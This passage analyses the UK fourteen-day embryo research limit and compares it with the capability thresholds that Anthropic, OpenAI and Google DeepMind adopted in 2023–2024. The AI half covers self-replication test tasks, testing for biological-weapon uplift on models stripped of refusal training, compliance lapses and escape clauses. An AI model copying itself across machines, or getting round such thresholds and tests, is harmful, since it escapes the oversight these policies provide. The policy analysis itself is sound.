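The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, in force from 31 January, added three permitted research purposes: learning about the development of embryos, learning about serious disease, and using that knowledge to develop treatments. Scientists with a licence could now clone embryos to obtain stem cells. The Scientist's *Therapeutic cloning of human embryos to go ahead* reports that the House of Lords approved the change by a majority of 120 and agreed to set up a committee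 on the subject. According to Hansard, that committee worked from March 2001 to February 2002, so it reported a year after the law changed.

The 2001 vote is weak evidence of the limit's strength, for two reasons. Ministers could add research purposes through regulations, but changing the number of days would have taken a new Act of Parliament, so the number was not up for decision. The people with the most to gain commercially from embryos also had no reason to campaign for a longer limit. Stem-cell researchers needed embryos less than a week old, and IVF clinics transfer embryos to the womb within days.

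The second change is a better test because Parliament passed a full Act and could have altered the fourteen-day limit. According to a UK Government memorandum, ministers began reviewing the law in 2004, consulted the public in late 2005 and published their proposals in December 2006. The 2008 Act allowed scientists with a licence to create human-animal hybrid embryos, for example by putting the nucleus of a human cell into an animal egg.

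Cloning also opened a gap in the 1990 Act that Parliament had to deal with. Parliament had written the Act, including its rule for when the fourteen days begin, for embryos made from egg and sperm, but scientists make a cloned embryo by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, went to court over whether the Act covered such embryos. Montgomery infers from the case that judges will tend to bring new techniques within the Act, because Parliament meant it to be comprehensive.

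In 2008 Parliament changed the start of the count to "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began" but kept the limit at fourteen days. Under the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, ministers can also widen some of its definitions by regulation as science develops, but they can't change the number of days that way. This was a sensible division, because it brought new kinds of embryo under the existing limit without reopening the argument about its length.

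The fourteen-day limit was also politically useful in 2008. Elves and McGuinness quote a briefing in which four scientific bodies, including the Royal Society and the Medical Research Council, assured MPs that nobody could grow a hybrid embryo beyond fourteen days or implant it in a woman or an animal. Many people found hybrids disturbing, and a fixed date for destroying them was an easy safeguard to explain. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* reports that Australia's 2006 reforms similarly permitted research on embryos made without fertilisation and kept the fourteen-day maximum.

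Scientists in these years wanted to do research for new purposes and on new kinds of embryo, and lawmakers allowed both. The original British framework also prohibited changes to the germ line, meaning genetic changes that children can pass on. A participant in the Nuffield workshop pointed out that this limit had since shifted to allow mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Britain continued to ban cloning to produce a baby. The fourteen-day limit also survived, but no one had much to gain from changing it.

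Franklin interprets the same history more favourably. In an interview with Christ's College, her Cambridge college, she says the fourteen-day rule increased public confidence in stem-cell research and mitochondrial donation, which struggled for acceptance in other countries. On this view, Parliament could loosen other parts of the law because the limit reassured people. Her view is compatible with the technical explanation, and the two may depend on each other. The limit reassured the public without hindering scientists, so both groups had reason to leave it alone.

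### A success that nobody had tested

Many later writers treat the rule's long life as an achievement. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, call it a "shining example" of policy made by agreement across disciplines. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, finds it remarkable that the rule has lasted more than three decades. The 2025 commentary *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* credits its clarity, stability and the public trust it has fostered, and concludes that governments should approach any change with care.

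Of these three qualities, clarity has the most direct support. Warnock had promised that with a limit in days "there can be no dispute", and nobody disputed whether an embryo had passed it. But the question never arose, because no embryo came within several days of the limit. South Korea and Taiwan also avoided such disputes, with the less precise wording she had warned against. Stability helps scientists plan their work, but it can't explain why the limit held, because a stable limit is simply one that holds. Trust may well have helped, though the evidence for it comes mostly from people inside the system.

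Chan, however, calls the limit "largely theoretical" when it was set, and Matthews, Iltis and colleagues say concerns about it remained "simply theoretical" until 2016. The limit's theoretical status is the stronger explanation of why nobody broke it up to 2015. It alone accounts for the same record under criminal law, voluntary guidance and no limit at all. Clarity and secure permission are more useful for explaining why politicians kept choosing fourteen days.

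A serious objection to the technical account is that the law may have helped keep scientists from growing embryos for two weeks by giving them little reason to learn how, though this was probably a minor factor. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports a longer limit, says the rule discourages projects that even approach day fourteen. If that was already true in the 1990s, the limit prevented some legal research, which a record of breaches would not show. But the days between nine and fourteen were legal throughout, and scientists could not reach them despite having good reasons to study them. Those days include the later part of implantation, which matters for understanding infertility and early miscarriage.

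Elves and McGuinness ask whether the compromise was acceptable only because nobody could breach it. If so, people who wanted to study later embryos lost nothing by agreeing to it, and might withdraw their support once they could do the experiments. Montgomery reports that opponents of research similarly worried that politicians, having offered the limit as a restraint on scientists, would remove it as soon as it began to restrict research.

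## 2016 to 2026: the embryo limit under pressure

On 4 May 2016, Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou's at the Rockefeller University in New York reported growing human embryos for twelve to thirteen days, several days longer than anyone had before. Some of the embryos might have lived past day fourteen, so obeying the limit could now mean stopping an experiment early.

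### Thirteen days in a dish

An embryo has to implant in the womb at about day seven to survive, and scientists had expected it to need chemical signals from the womb to develop any further. The Cambridge team had already found a way to grow mouse embryos through this stage in a dish. Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for human embryos in *Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*. They thawed surplus IVF embryos that patients had donated, removed the outer shell, let the embryos attach to a plastic dish, and changed the nutrient medium after two days. Without womb tissue, some embryos formed a flat disc, with the future amniotic cavity on one side and the beginnings of a yolk sac on the other.

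The method was unreliable. Among 59 embryos the team studied at various points up to day eleven, 29 kept the cells that go on to form the body, and only nine formed the cavity. The evidence for growth to day twelve or thirteen comes from five embryos, three of which developed correctly. The team stopped there, citing the internationally recognised limit of fourteen days or the first signs of the primitive streak.

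A limit counted in days needs an agreed starting point. IVF laboratories usually call the day of fertilisation day zero, while the British Act counts it as the first of the fourteen days. If the Cambridge team followed the usual laboratory practice, it stopped on the last day the law allowed when it stopped on day thirteen.

The New York group had learned the method from Cambridge. According to The Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*, the group's embryos passed the normal landmarks up to day twelve, and the group ended its experiments on day fourteen to comply with international guidelines. No federal law required this, and a private foundation and the university funded the work. This is better evidence of the limit's strength than anything from the previous twenty-five years, because the scientists stopped a working experiment even though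 they faced no legal penalty for continuing.

They may have given up little, since so few embryos had developed properly by then that perhaps none would have reached day sixteen. What they had given up became clearer later, when researchers grew monkey embryos for up to twenty-one days, which suggested human embryos could also survive past fourteen. A review by Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, still put the longest human cultures at fourteen days. Scientists seem to have kept to the limit for nine years after it began to matter, including in countries where it was only a guideline.

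### The first calls for change

The first call to revisit the rule appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the Rockefeller experiment. Its authors were the bioethicists Insoo Hyun and Josephine Johnston and Amy Wilkerson, an administrator at Rockefeller itself. They did not propose a new number. As The Hastings Center summarised their position, the rule had served a divided society better than a ban or a free-for-all would have, and Johnston said that re-examining it need not mean overturning it. The geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge, whom PET's *Human embryos grown in lab for 13 days* quoted, warned that an extension "might be opening a can of worms" and that scientists should not settle the question alone. (PET is the Progress Educational Trust.)

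Morris, who had worked on the mouse method in Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory, was less cautious. In *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (2017), she wrote that there was "now a strong argument" for extending the limit. She noted that almost half of fertilised eggs die before a woman knows she is pregnant, and that up to a fifth of pregnancies then fail within the first seven weeks. To understand why, scientists would need to watch gastrulation, the movement of cells through the primitive streak to form the body's layers.

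Gastrulation, when the body plan starts to form, begins at about day fourteen and takes roughly a week. This was one reason the Warnock committee had set the limit there, and it was also what embryologists most wanted to study.

Miscarriage is a somewhat weaker medical reason to extend the limit than birth defects are. *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a 2026 review of the science and its regulation, places most embryo losses before or during implantation, a period that researchers can already study legally. Many congenital defects, including some heart defects, originate during gastrulation, and the existing limit obstructs research on them.

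### The ISSCR removes its ban

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, publishes guidelines that have no legal force but that many scientists, funders and journals follow. Its 2016 edition sorted experiments into those that needed ordinary review, those that needed specialised review, and those it prohibited. The prohibited experiments included growing an intact human embryo past fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first.

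In May 2021 the ISSCR dropped the fourteen-day limit from its guidelines. The working group behind the change explained its reasoning in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021). Research up to day fourteen still needed specialised review. Before longer cultures could go through the same review, a country's national academies, funders and regulators would have to lead a public discussion of the science and the ethics. If that discussion produced broad public support, and if local law allowed the research, a specialised committee could consider a project. The committee would ask whether the scientific aim justified the extra days and make sure that researchers used as few embryos as possible.

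In Kaplow's terms, the ISSCR had replaced a rule with a standard, and it set no new maximum. "Broad public support" has no exact measure, and the working group did not say how much support would be enough or who would judge. Nothing changed in countries where the limit was law, and Scientific American reported at the time that there were at least a dozen. The effect was greatest in countries such as the United States that relied on professional guidelines.

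The working group debated for fourteen months. Its members were "predominantly in favor" of extending the limit. Some disagreed, but all eventually accepted removing the prohibition. They also recorded good arguments for waiting. Scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had much to learn about it. The methods for reaching day fourteen still needed work. Researchers also ought to show the public what the old compromise had achieved before asking for a new one.

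The group included Brivanlou, who had run the Rockefeller experiment, and Kathy Niakan, a co-author of the Cambridge paper. They knew the science as well as anyone but also stood to gain from a longer limit. The British Parliament had guarded against such conflicts of interest when it set up the HFEA.

Critics accused the ISSCR of acting out of expediency. A commentary published by the Royal Society of Canada called the decision a mistake and found "no legitimate reason" to remove the rule before the public had been consulted. It said a real consultation might have favoured a shorter limit, and warned that countries without laws of their own could become havens for controversial experiments. Lovell-Badge, who led the revision, answered that the ISSCR was "not simply giving green lights", and expected reviews to become tougher the longer a scientist wanted to keep an embryo in culture.

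The ISSCR had good reason to ask for a public discussion, since the science had changed, but a much weaker reason for dropping the ban before that discussion took place. The working group explained that the ISSCR re-evaluated its guidelines only every five years, so this was the moment to start the discussion. But the ISSCR could have called for it while keeping the ban. It also didn't have to wait five years to change its mind, since it rewrote its section on embryo models after four years and left the rest unchanged (ISSCR, 2025).

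### Why twenty-eight days

In 2018 Appleby and Bredenoord suggested a limit of twenty-eight days. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended the same limit in 2023. The HFEA, which enforces the fourteen-day limit in Britain, also recommended twenty-eight days in 2024. In 2025 *Nature* published a road map for reaching twenty-eight days. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford University, has argued for thirty-five.

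The main scientific reason for choosing day twenty-eight is that it would close a gap in what researchers can observe. They can follow embryos in a dish for the first two weeks, and from about the fourth week they can examine tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy. Such tissue is very rare from earlier stages, when few women know they are pregnant. In 2021 Clark and colleagues described a considerable gap in knowledge between the second week and the fourth. On this argument, scientists don't need embryos in a dish beyond day twenty-eight because they can study donated tissue instead.

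This gives the number a basis that seventeen or twenty days would lack. Twenty-eight days is also exactly four weeks and falls at about the time the neural tube closes, so it could serve as a focal point. But its basis is what scientists need rather than the features of the embryo that provided most of the reasons for fourteen days. By day twenty-eight an embryo has passed every landmark that supporters of fourteen days relied on. McLaren's argument about pain no longer applies in its simple form, so supporters of twenty-eight days need the more technical claim that neural tissue is present but cannot yet produce any feeling. That is very likely true, since the brain has barely begun to form, but it is harder to explain to a sceptical public.

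A twenty-eight-day limit may also be beyond what scientists can reach, as the fourteen-day limit was when they first agreed to it. Nobody has shown that a human embryo can survive in a dish for close to four weeks, and the monkey embryo cultures that the ISSCR's working group found encouraging lasted three. The new limit would probably not prevent any experiment that laboratories can do today.

Some philosophers doubt that either number has a principled basis. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* observes that if an embryo has full moral status because of its species or its potential, destroying it on day ten is as wrong as on day twenty. If moral status depends on what the embryo can currently do or feel, fourteen days is far too strict. The rule makes sense only as a compromise between people who hold these views, which fairly describes how the Warnock committee reached it.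 But if the rule is a compromise, better culture methods are not in themselves a reason to change the number. They increase the amount of research that supporters give up under the rule, but they don't change the objection of people who believe the embryo has full moral status.

### A limit that moves when it binds

The best argument against an extension is that it would confirm what opponents of embryo research had feared. For twenty-five years the limit didn't restrict scientists, because they couldn't keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. On the day researchers announced that they could, prominent scientists and ethicists asked to renegotiate the limit. If people move a limit once it starts to restrict their work, then it never limited them.

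The argument is even stronger because the usual reason for extending the limit is that studying later embryos would yield valuable knowledge. Nobody doubted this in 1984. The fixed limit was meant to settle in advance that such knowledge would not be a sufficient reason to continue. If it is sufficient on day fourteen, it is hard to see why it would not be on day twenty-eight, when scientists will presumably still have questions about day twenty-nine. Greely's proposal already shows that day twenty-eight is not an obvious place to stop.

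Warnock herself opposed extending the limit. In a 2018 interview quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, she said of the proposal, "I hope that won't happen". She thought limits on embryo development were politically essential.

Supporters of an extension can answer that no law is meant to last for ever. The Warnock committee weighed the respect owed to embryos against the benefits of research, and a later Parliament is entitled to weigh them again when the benefits have grown. Campaigning to change a limit is also different from breaking it. The scientists who want more time have mostly asked for it openly, and have continued to destroy their embryos by day fourteen while they wait.

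This answer works better for Britain than for the ISSCR. In Britain, people who want a longer limit have to persuade Parliament, which also represents their opponents. The ISSCR removed its own ban on the advice of a panel drawn largely from the people the ban restrained. But the opponents also assume that the limit has moved, and in most places it has not. The law has blocked feasible experiments for up to ten years, and the campaign against it has so far produced only recommendations.

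### Asking the public

The ISSCR had made public support a condition of going past fourteen days, so both sides needed to know what the public thought. In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of British scientists who study early development, commissioned a public dialogue with 70 people. Many were open to a longer limit if regulation stayed strict. In a 2026 briefing for Parliament, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics refers more carefully to evidence of "some public support" for an extension. A dialogue in which 70 people spend hours with experts can show which considerations matter to an informed public, but not how many voters would support an extension.

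The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' own review is larger, and its organisers have less at stake. It began in early 2025 with money from Wellcome, a charitable foundation that also funds much biomedical research. The Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes a dialogue in two stages. In the first, about 200 people took part in workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions across the four nations of the United Kingdom. Charities recruited them, partly to reach groups that medical research tends to overlook. The second was a Citizens' Summit of 100 to 110 people, whom the polling company Ipsos chose from a panel of 25,000 to reflect the population. Each received £540 for a series of online and in-person meetings, which the Council announced in February 2026.

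The participants did not vote, because the organisers wanted to learn how people reason about keeping, changing or abolishing the rule, and a vote among a hundred people would have been easy to misuse. Without a vote, the summit can't establish whether there is broad public support in the ISSCR's sense, so someone will have to read the discussions and judge.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics appointed an independent group to check that the materials for its public dialogue were balanced. Nick Hopwood, a historian of science, chaired the group, whose members included ethicists, clinicians, an adviser on faith, and Marta Shahbazi, the first author of the 2016 Cambridge paper. The Council's *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) records that members asked for the report to cover views in favour of a lower limit, or none. They also wanted to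 know whether and why participants had changed their minds during the process, which matters because people who hear mainly from researchers may come to share their priorities.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics first promised its final report for mid-2026. By April it had postponed the report to the autumn, to be published on the same day as the findings of the public dialogue. It does not seem to have published either by early December. The Council's web page *Public dialogue*, updated on 3 December, presents three possible approaches to the rule, illustrated by nine fictional conversations, and recommends none.

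No country appears to have lengthened a legal limit of fourteen days. The Dutch advice of 2023 has not become law. In 2021, the French parliament wrote a fourteen-day limit into its bioethics law, a few months after the ISSCR had dropped its own. That law is due for another update, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the update might change for embryos and embryo models.

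### Embryos without a first day

While people argued about how many days the limit should allow, scientists were learning to study later development with embryo models instead of embryos. Under the right conditions, stem cells arrange themselves into a model of part or all of an early embryo. Scientists can make these models in large numbers and alter their genes at will.

An embryo model has no day of fertilisation, and counting from the day a scientist assembles the cells doesn't work well either. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* explains that models can skip whole stages and do not develop at a predictable pace. If a model started out resembling a ten-day embryo and then developed at the normal speed, after fourteen days in the dish it would resemble a twenty-four-day embryo. The laboratory would have complied with the fourteen-day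 limit even though the model had developed well past the stage at which the limit was meant to stop research.

An inspector could look for the primitive streak instead of counting days, but that would bring back the disputes Warnock wanted to avoid. Some embryo models also develop only certain tissues, so it may be unclear what a streak in one of them means.

In 2021 the ISSCR exempted embryo models from the fourteen-day limit, reasoning that most laws did not treat them as embryos. It divided them by the tissues they contained. "Integrated" models, which contained the tissues that form the placenta and yolk sac as well as those that form the body, needed specialised review. For the others, scientists normally only had to report their work. The theory was that a model without these supporting tissues could not develop very far.

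The theory soon failed because scientists made models that skipped the earliest stages and resembled embryos during or just after implantation. Some of these became highly organised even without the cells that form the placenta, so the most advanced work could fall into the category with the lightest oversight. By 2025 one group had cultured blastoids, models of a five- or six-day embryo, for up to twenty-one days, though they were less organised than the best monkey embryos.

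The 2025 update dropped the distinction. Under the recommendations that Clark and colleagues drew up for it, every three-dimensional model organised like an embryo needs specialised review. The scientist must explain why a simpler model would not do and propose a time limit tied to the stage of development under study. A committee that has followed the work can extend the limit, but open-ended culture is never acceptable. These limits suit such varied models better than a fixed number of days. However, they are much harder for an outsider to check, because each project has its own limit and someone has to examine the model to see how far it has developed.

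The ISSCR kept bright lines for certain acts. It prohibits transferring an embryo model to a human or animal womb and, since 2025, growing one in an artificial system designed to bring it to viability, the point at which it could survive as a baby. The ban on transfer is as clear as the fourteen-day limit, but the ban on artificial systems depends partly on what the system is designed to do, which a laboratory could dispute.

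Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, find further gaps. A team could split the steps that make a model more complete across several projects, none of which looks advanced enough on its own to need specialised review. It is also unclear where an embryo model ends and a simpler three-dimensional structure begins. Both problems arise because the limit depends on a description of the model instead of a fixed number of days.

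Countries have responded differently. In 2024, British scientists and PET drew up a voluntary code of practice under which a committee reviews projects individually, and the ISSCR's working group drew on the code. *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* reports that Japan has separate laws and guidelines for the kinds of research that the ISSCR covers in one document, so Japan had no single framework to adapt. *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (McKay, 2026) reports that no law in the United States determines when a model has become an embryo.

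Australia applied its existing limit to embryo-like structures. In 2020, researchers there told the licensing committee that they had made such structures from reprogrammed body cells. The committee immediately halted further experiments, then decided that the structures met the legal definition of a human embryo. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* recounts that the first licence, in October 2022, required the researchers to stop before fourteen days, or earlier if they saw signs of the primitive streak or of gastrulation. Australia thus kept its bright line, but doing so paused the experiments for more than two years and meant treating as embryos structures that many biologists think are not embryos.

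### Who stands to profit

Most of the pressure on the fourteen-day limit has come from scientists who want to make discoveries, and from the charities and universities that fund them. Readers of *Science* voted the 2016 experiments their breakthrough of the year, and whoever first describes human gastrulation in a living embryo will be famous among biologists. But there is no obvious commercial product that requires a twenty-day-old embryo.

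IVF clinics have an indirect interest in extending the limit. Simon Fishel and Alison Campbell, who co-wrote the Cambridge paper, worked for CARE Fertility, a private chain of clinics, and research on implantation could help clinics improve their success rates. But most of what clinics need to know about implantation can be learned within the legal fourteen days.

Commercial interest is greater in embryo models. In 2021 Clark and colleagues expected them to help find new drugs, hormone-free contraceptives, and better fluids for growing IVF embryos. Models also exist in numbers that suit industry, whereas donated embryos are scarce. The first Australian licence allowed up to 117,010 models. Renewal Bio, an Israeli company co-founded by the stem-cell biologist Jacob Hanna, hopes to grow models from a patient's own cells as a source of tissue for transplants. These models would have to develop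 well past the equivalent of day fourteen.

A company with such plans doesn't need to campaign against the fourteen-day limit, because in most countries the limit doesn't apply to it. The rule's record since 2016 is therefore evidence that it can survive pressure from ambitious scientists, but little evidence of whether it could survive pressure from investors.

The rules that do restrict companies are newer and weaker. In 2025 Clark and colleagues reported that "commercial and other groups" were raising the possibility of building an embryo in the laboratory and bringing it to viability, and they explicitly included commercial projects in the new prohibition. But the ISSCR can't fine anyone or close a laboratory. Its guidelines work mainly because scientists need grants, university approval and journals to publish their results, and a privately funded company can do without all three.

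## 2023 to 2024: AI companies adopt capability thresholds

The AI companies that began to limit themselves in 2023 had less knowledge to work from than the Warnock committee did. Embryologists in 1984 already knew roughly what happened in the first weeks of development and in what order. By 2023, nobody had built an AI model that could guide an amateur to a working biological weapon, so nobody knew how large such a model would be or when it would appear.

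Anthropic (2023) published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. It modelled the policy loosely on biosafety levels, the American standards for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Unlike the strictest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the higher levels in Anthropic's policy covered models that did not yet exist. The company compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". It thought the next generation of models might be dangerous but could not tell how much more training would make them so. OpenAI followed in December and called its own thresholds speculative. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework the following May, it described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models".

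A capability threshold avoids two problems with a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train any model. The number a company picked would have been a guess, and it would not have accounted for the abilities a model gains after its main training, through tools, better instructions or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

Capability thresholds also suited the companies commercially. A cap on model size would have blocked some company's next product, while a capability threshold restricted very little until a model reached it in testing. Anthropic said its aim was to make more capable models safe to use, not to prohibit them.

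### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy with advice from ARC Evals, now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels. Level 1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time.

A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The company defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not define level 4, but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

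Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, to catch improvements from tools and fine-tuning. It also promised to test them after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a company doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, effective compute quadruples.

A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic added a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, a test at 99 units gives no warning, training continues, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, at just under 400. The warning is late, but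 the model is still well short of 600. The buffer only works if the testers have a good idea of how much compute would make a model dangerous, and nobody had seen a model at that level.

The test for self-copying was the most exact. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads copies of an AI agent across poorly protected machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. This test was close to a bright line, although Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

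If a test suggested that a model was near the threshold, training could continue only if the level 3 security measures were already in place. Otherwise, Anthropic had to pause training and find out how close the model was. If it was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and had the security ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also could not release a level 3 model unless leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get serious help from it and had failed.

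Anthropic originally promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. But if it concluded that a test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to level 3, it could write new tests, have its board approve the change and resume training. That is sensible when a test is badly designed, but Anthropic would be judging its own test just when it had the most to lose from the result. The fourteen-day rule gives a laboratory no similar way to reconsider its limit.

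### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used ratings of low, medium, high and critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model received one rating before safeguards and another after. OpenAI would release a model only if it was rated medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it was rated high or below.

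Some of the ratings were hard to apply. For example, a model was rated high for persuasion if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". The blogger thezvi welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but found it very vague in places, and thought it depended on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the measurements.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds critical capability levels. If a model triggered an early warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release "or implement additional protocols". Its example of such a protocol was a more precise test, so it could respond to a warning by testing again. Google DeepMind had also described several grades of security and release safeguards, but had not yet matched them to thresholds. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

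| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When tests were due | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough in methods | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Biological threshold | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines and textbooks | Meaningfully better help for anyone with basic training in the field (rated high) | Significant help for a non-expert, compared with other means |
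| If safeguards were not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium, no further development above high | Put the model on hold, or take additional steps |
| Who decided | The board approved changes to the policy, and a designated employee oversaw it | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board could overrule | Not specified |

OpenAI was the most explicit about who was in charge. One team ran the tests, an internal advisory group made recommendations, and the chief executive decided. The advisory group could not block a decision by withholding its advice. OpenAI described a pause as a last resort.

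### One threshold from start to finish

The biological-weapons threshold shows how much judgement these policies required. The revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in October 2024 set out the procedure in the most detail.

Anthropic's staff, advised by outside specialists, first worked out who might attempt an attack and what was stopping them. They decided that a model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science education make and use a weapon. They assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year but no specialist expertise, and compared the model's help with what was available online in 2023. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how to choose a more specific threshold. It planned to share a list of specific abilities that would concern it with government AI safety institutes, but kept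 the list confidential, so the public could not check a model against it.

The company then had to turn this description into a test. One method is to give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, and compare how well they do. OpenAI sketched such an experiment, in which students with some biology coursework would write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, using a search engine either alone or with the model. Graders would score the instructions on criteria including accuracy and completeness. The result depends partly on how hard the testers try to get the model to help. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will look harmless, so Anthropic committed to testing versions without that training and using techniques available to a realistic attacker.

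Suppose the novices with the model score 45 out of 100 on average and those without it score 30. Neither company had said whether a gap of fifteen points would count as "significant" or "meaningful". At Anthropic, staff would write a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the argument was good enough. If it wasn't, the company had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This was a strength of the 2024 version, because unclear results counted against the model and became common the following year. The board would see the decision before the model's release but did not have to approve it.

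Crossing the threshold triggered two sets of safeguards. The first was meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, through refusals, automatic monitoring and quick fixes for workarounds. The second was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the model's weights, but was not meant to stop states that targeted the company specifically. For the safeguards against misuse, testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but Anthropic set no pass mark.

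The same two people decided whether the safeguards were good enough. If the safeguards were not ready, the two could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, and it expected this to be rare. The two officials also interpreted any ambiguous wording in the policy.

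Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would not cover whether its decisions were right. No outsider had to agree to those decisions at any stage, whereas a British embryologist needs a licence from the HFEA, whose chair cannot be an embryo researcher.

### The first year's lapses

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance when it revised the policy in October 2024. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the sample tasks for self-copying without first updating the policy, as the policy could be read to require. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. In one area, the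 tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three days, which mattered mainly because they were the one breach that anyone could have confirmed from the dates alone. The missing buffer was more serious, because the whole case for continuing to train between tests depended on having one. Anthropic had promised to measure the buffer but conceded that its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

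Anthropic responded by loosening the requirements. It extended the three-month interval to six months, saying that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, and dropped the sixfold buffer. It also decided that the self-copying abilities in its original threshold did not require level 3 safeguards, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint for closer study. In Kaplow's terms, several rules had become standards within thirteen months. The reasons were respectable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would probably never have found. But the changes removed the parts of the policy that outsiders could most easily have checked.

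The thresholds had not yet held back a product, because all of Anthropic's models were still at level 2. In 2023 Anthropic expected its level 3 requirements to become difficult constraints within a year or two. The fourteen-day embryo limit had also been easy to comply with at first, and for much longer.

### The escape clause

Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause from the beginning. In the 2023 version, Anthropic reserved it for "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state or other "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful in the defence. Anthropic could then imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but only after consulting governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

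The 2024 version moved the clause to a footnote and made it much broader. It now applied if another developer were to pass, "or be on track to imminently pass, a Capability Threshold" without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger, and wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It no longer had to consult a government before doing so, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not include this change in its published list of the revision's most notable changes.

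The other developer could now be an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards, not only a rogue state. Commercial pressure to loosen a limit is greatest in that situation. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite the others. Anthropic had seen this danger in 2023, when it refused to measure its models' risk against that of other companies' models because doing so could start a race to the bottom. It wrote that just because other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

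The argument for the broader clause is that a company that stops alone may lose its market to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. That may be true, but it means the promise to pause always depended on what competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. Many people still took the pause commitment as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

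### The Seoul commitments

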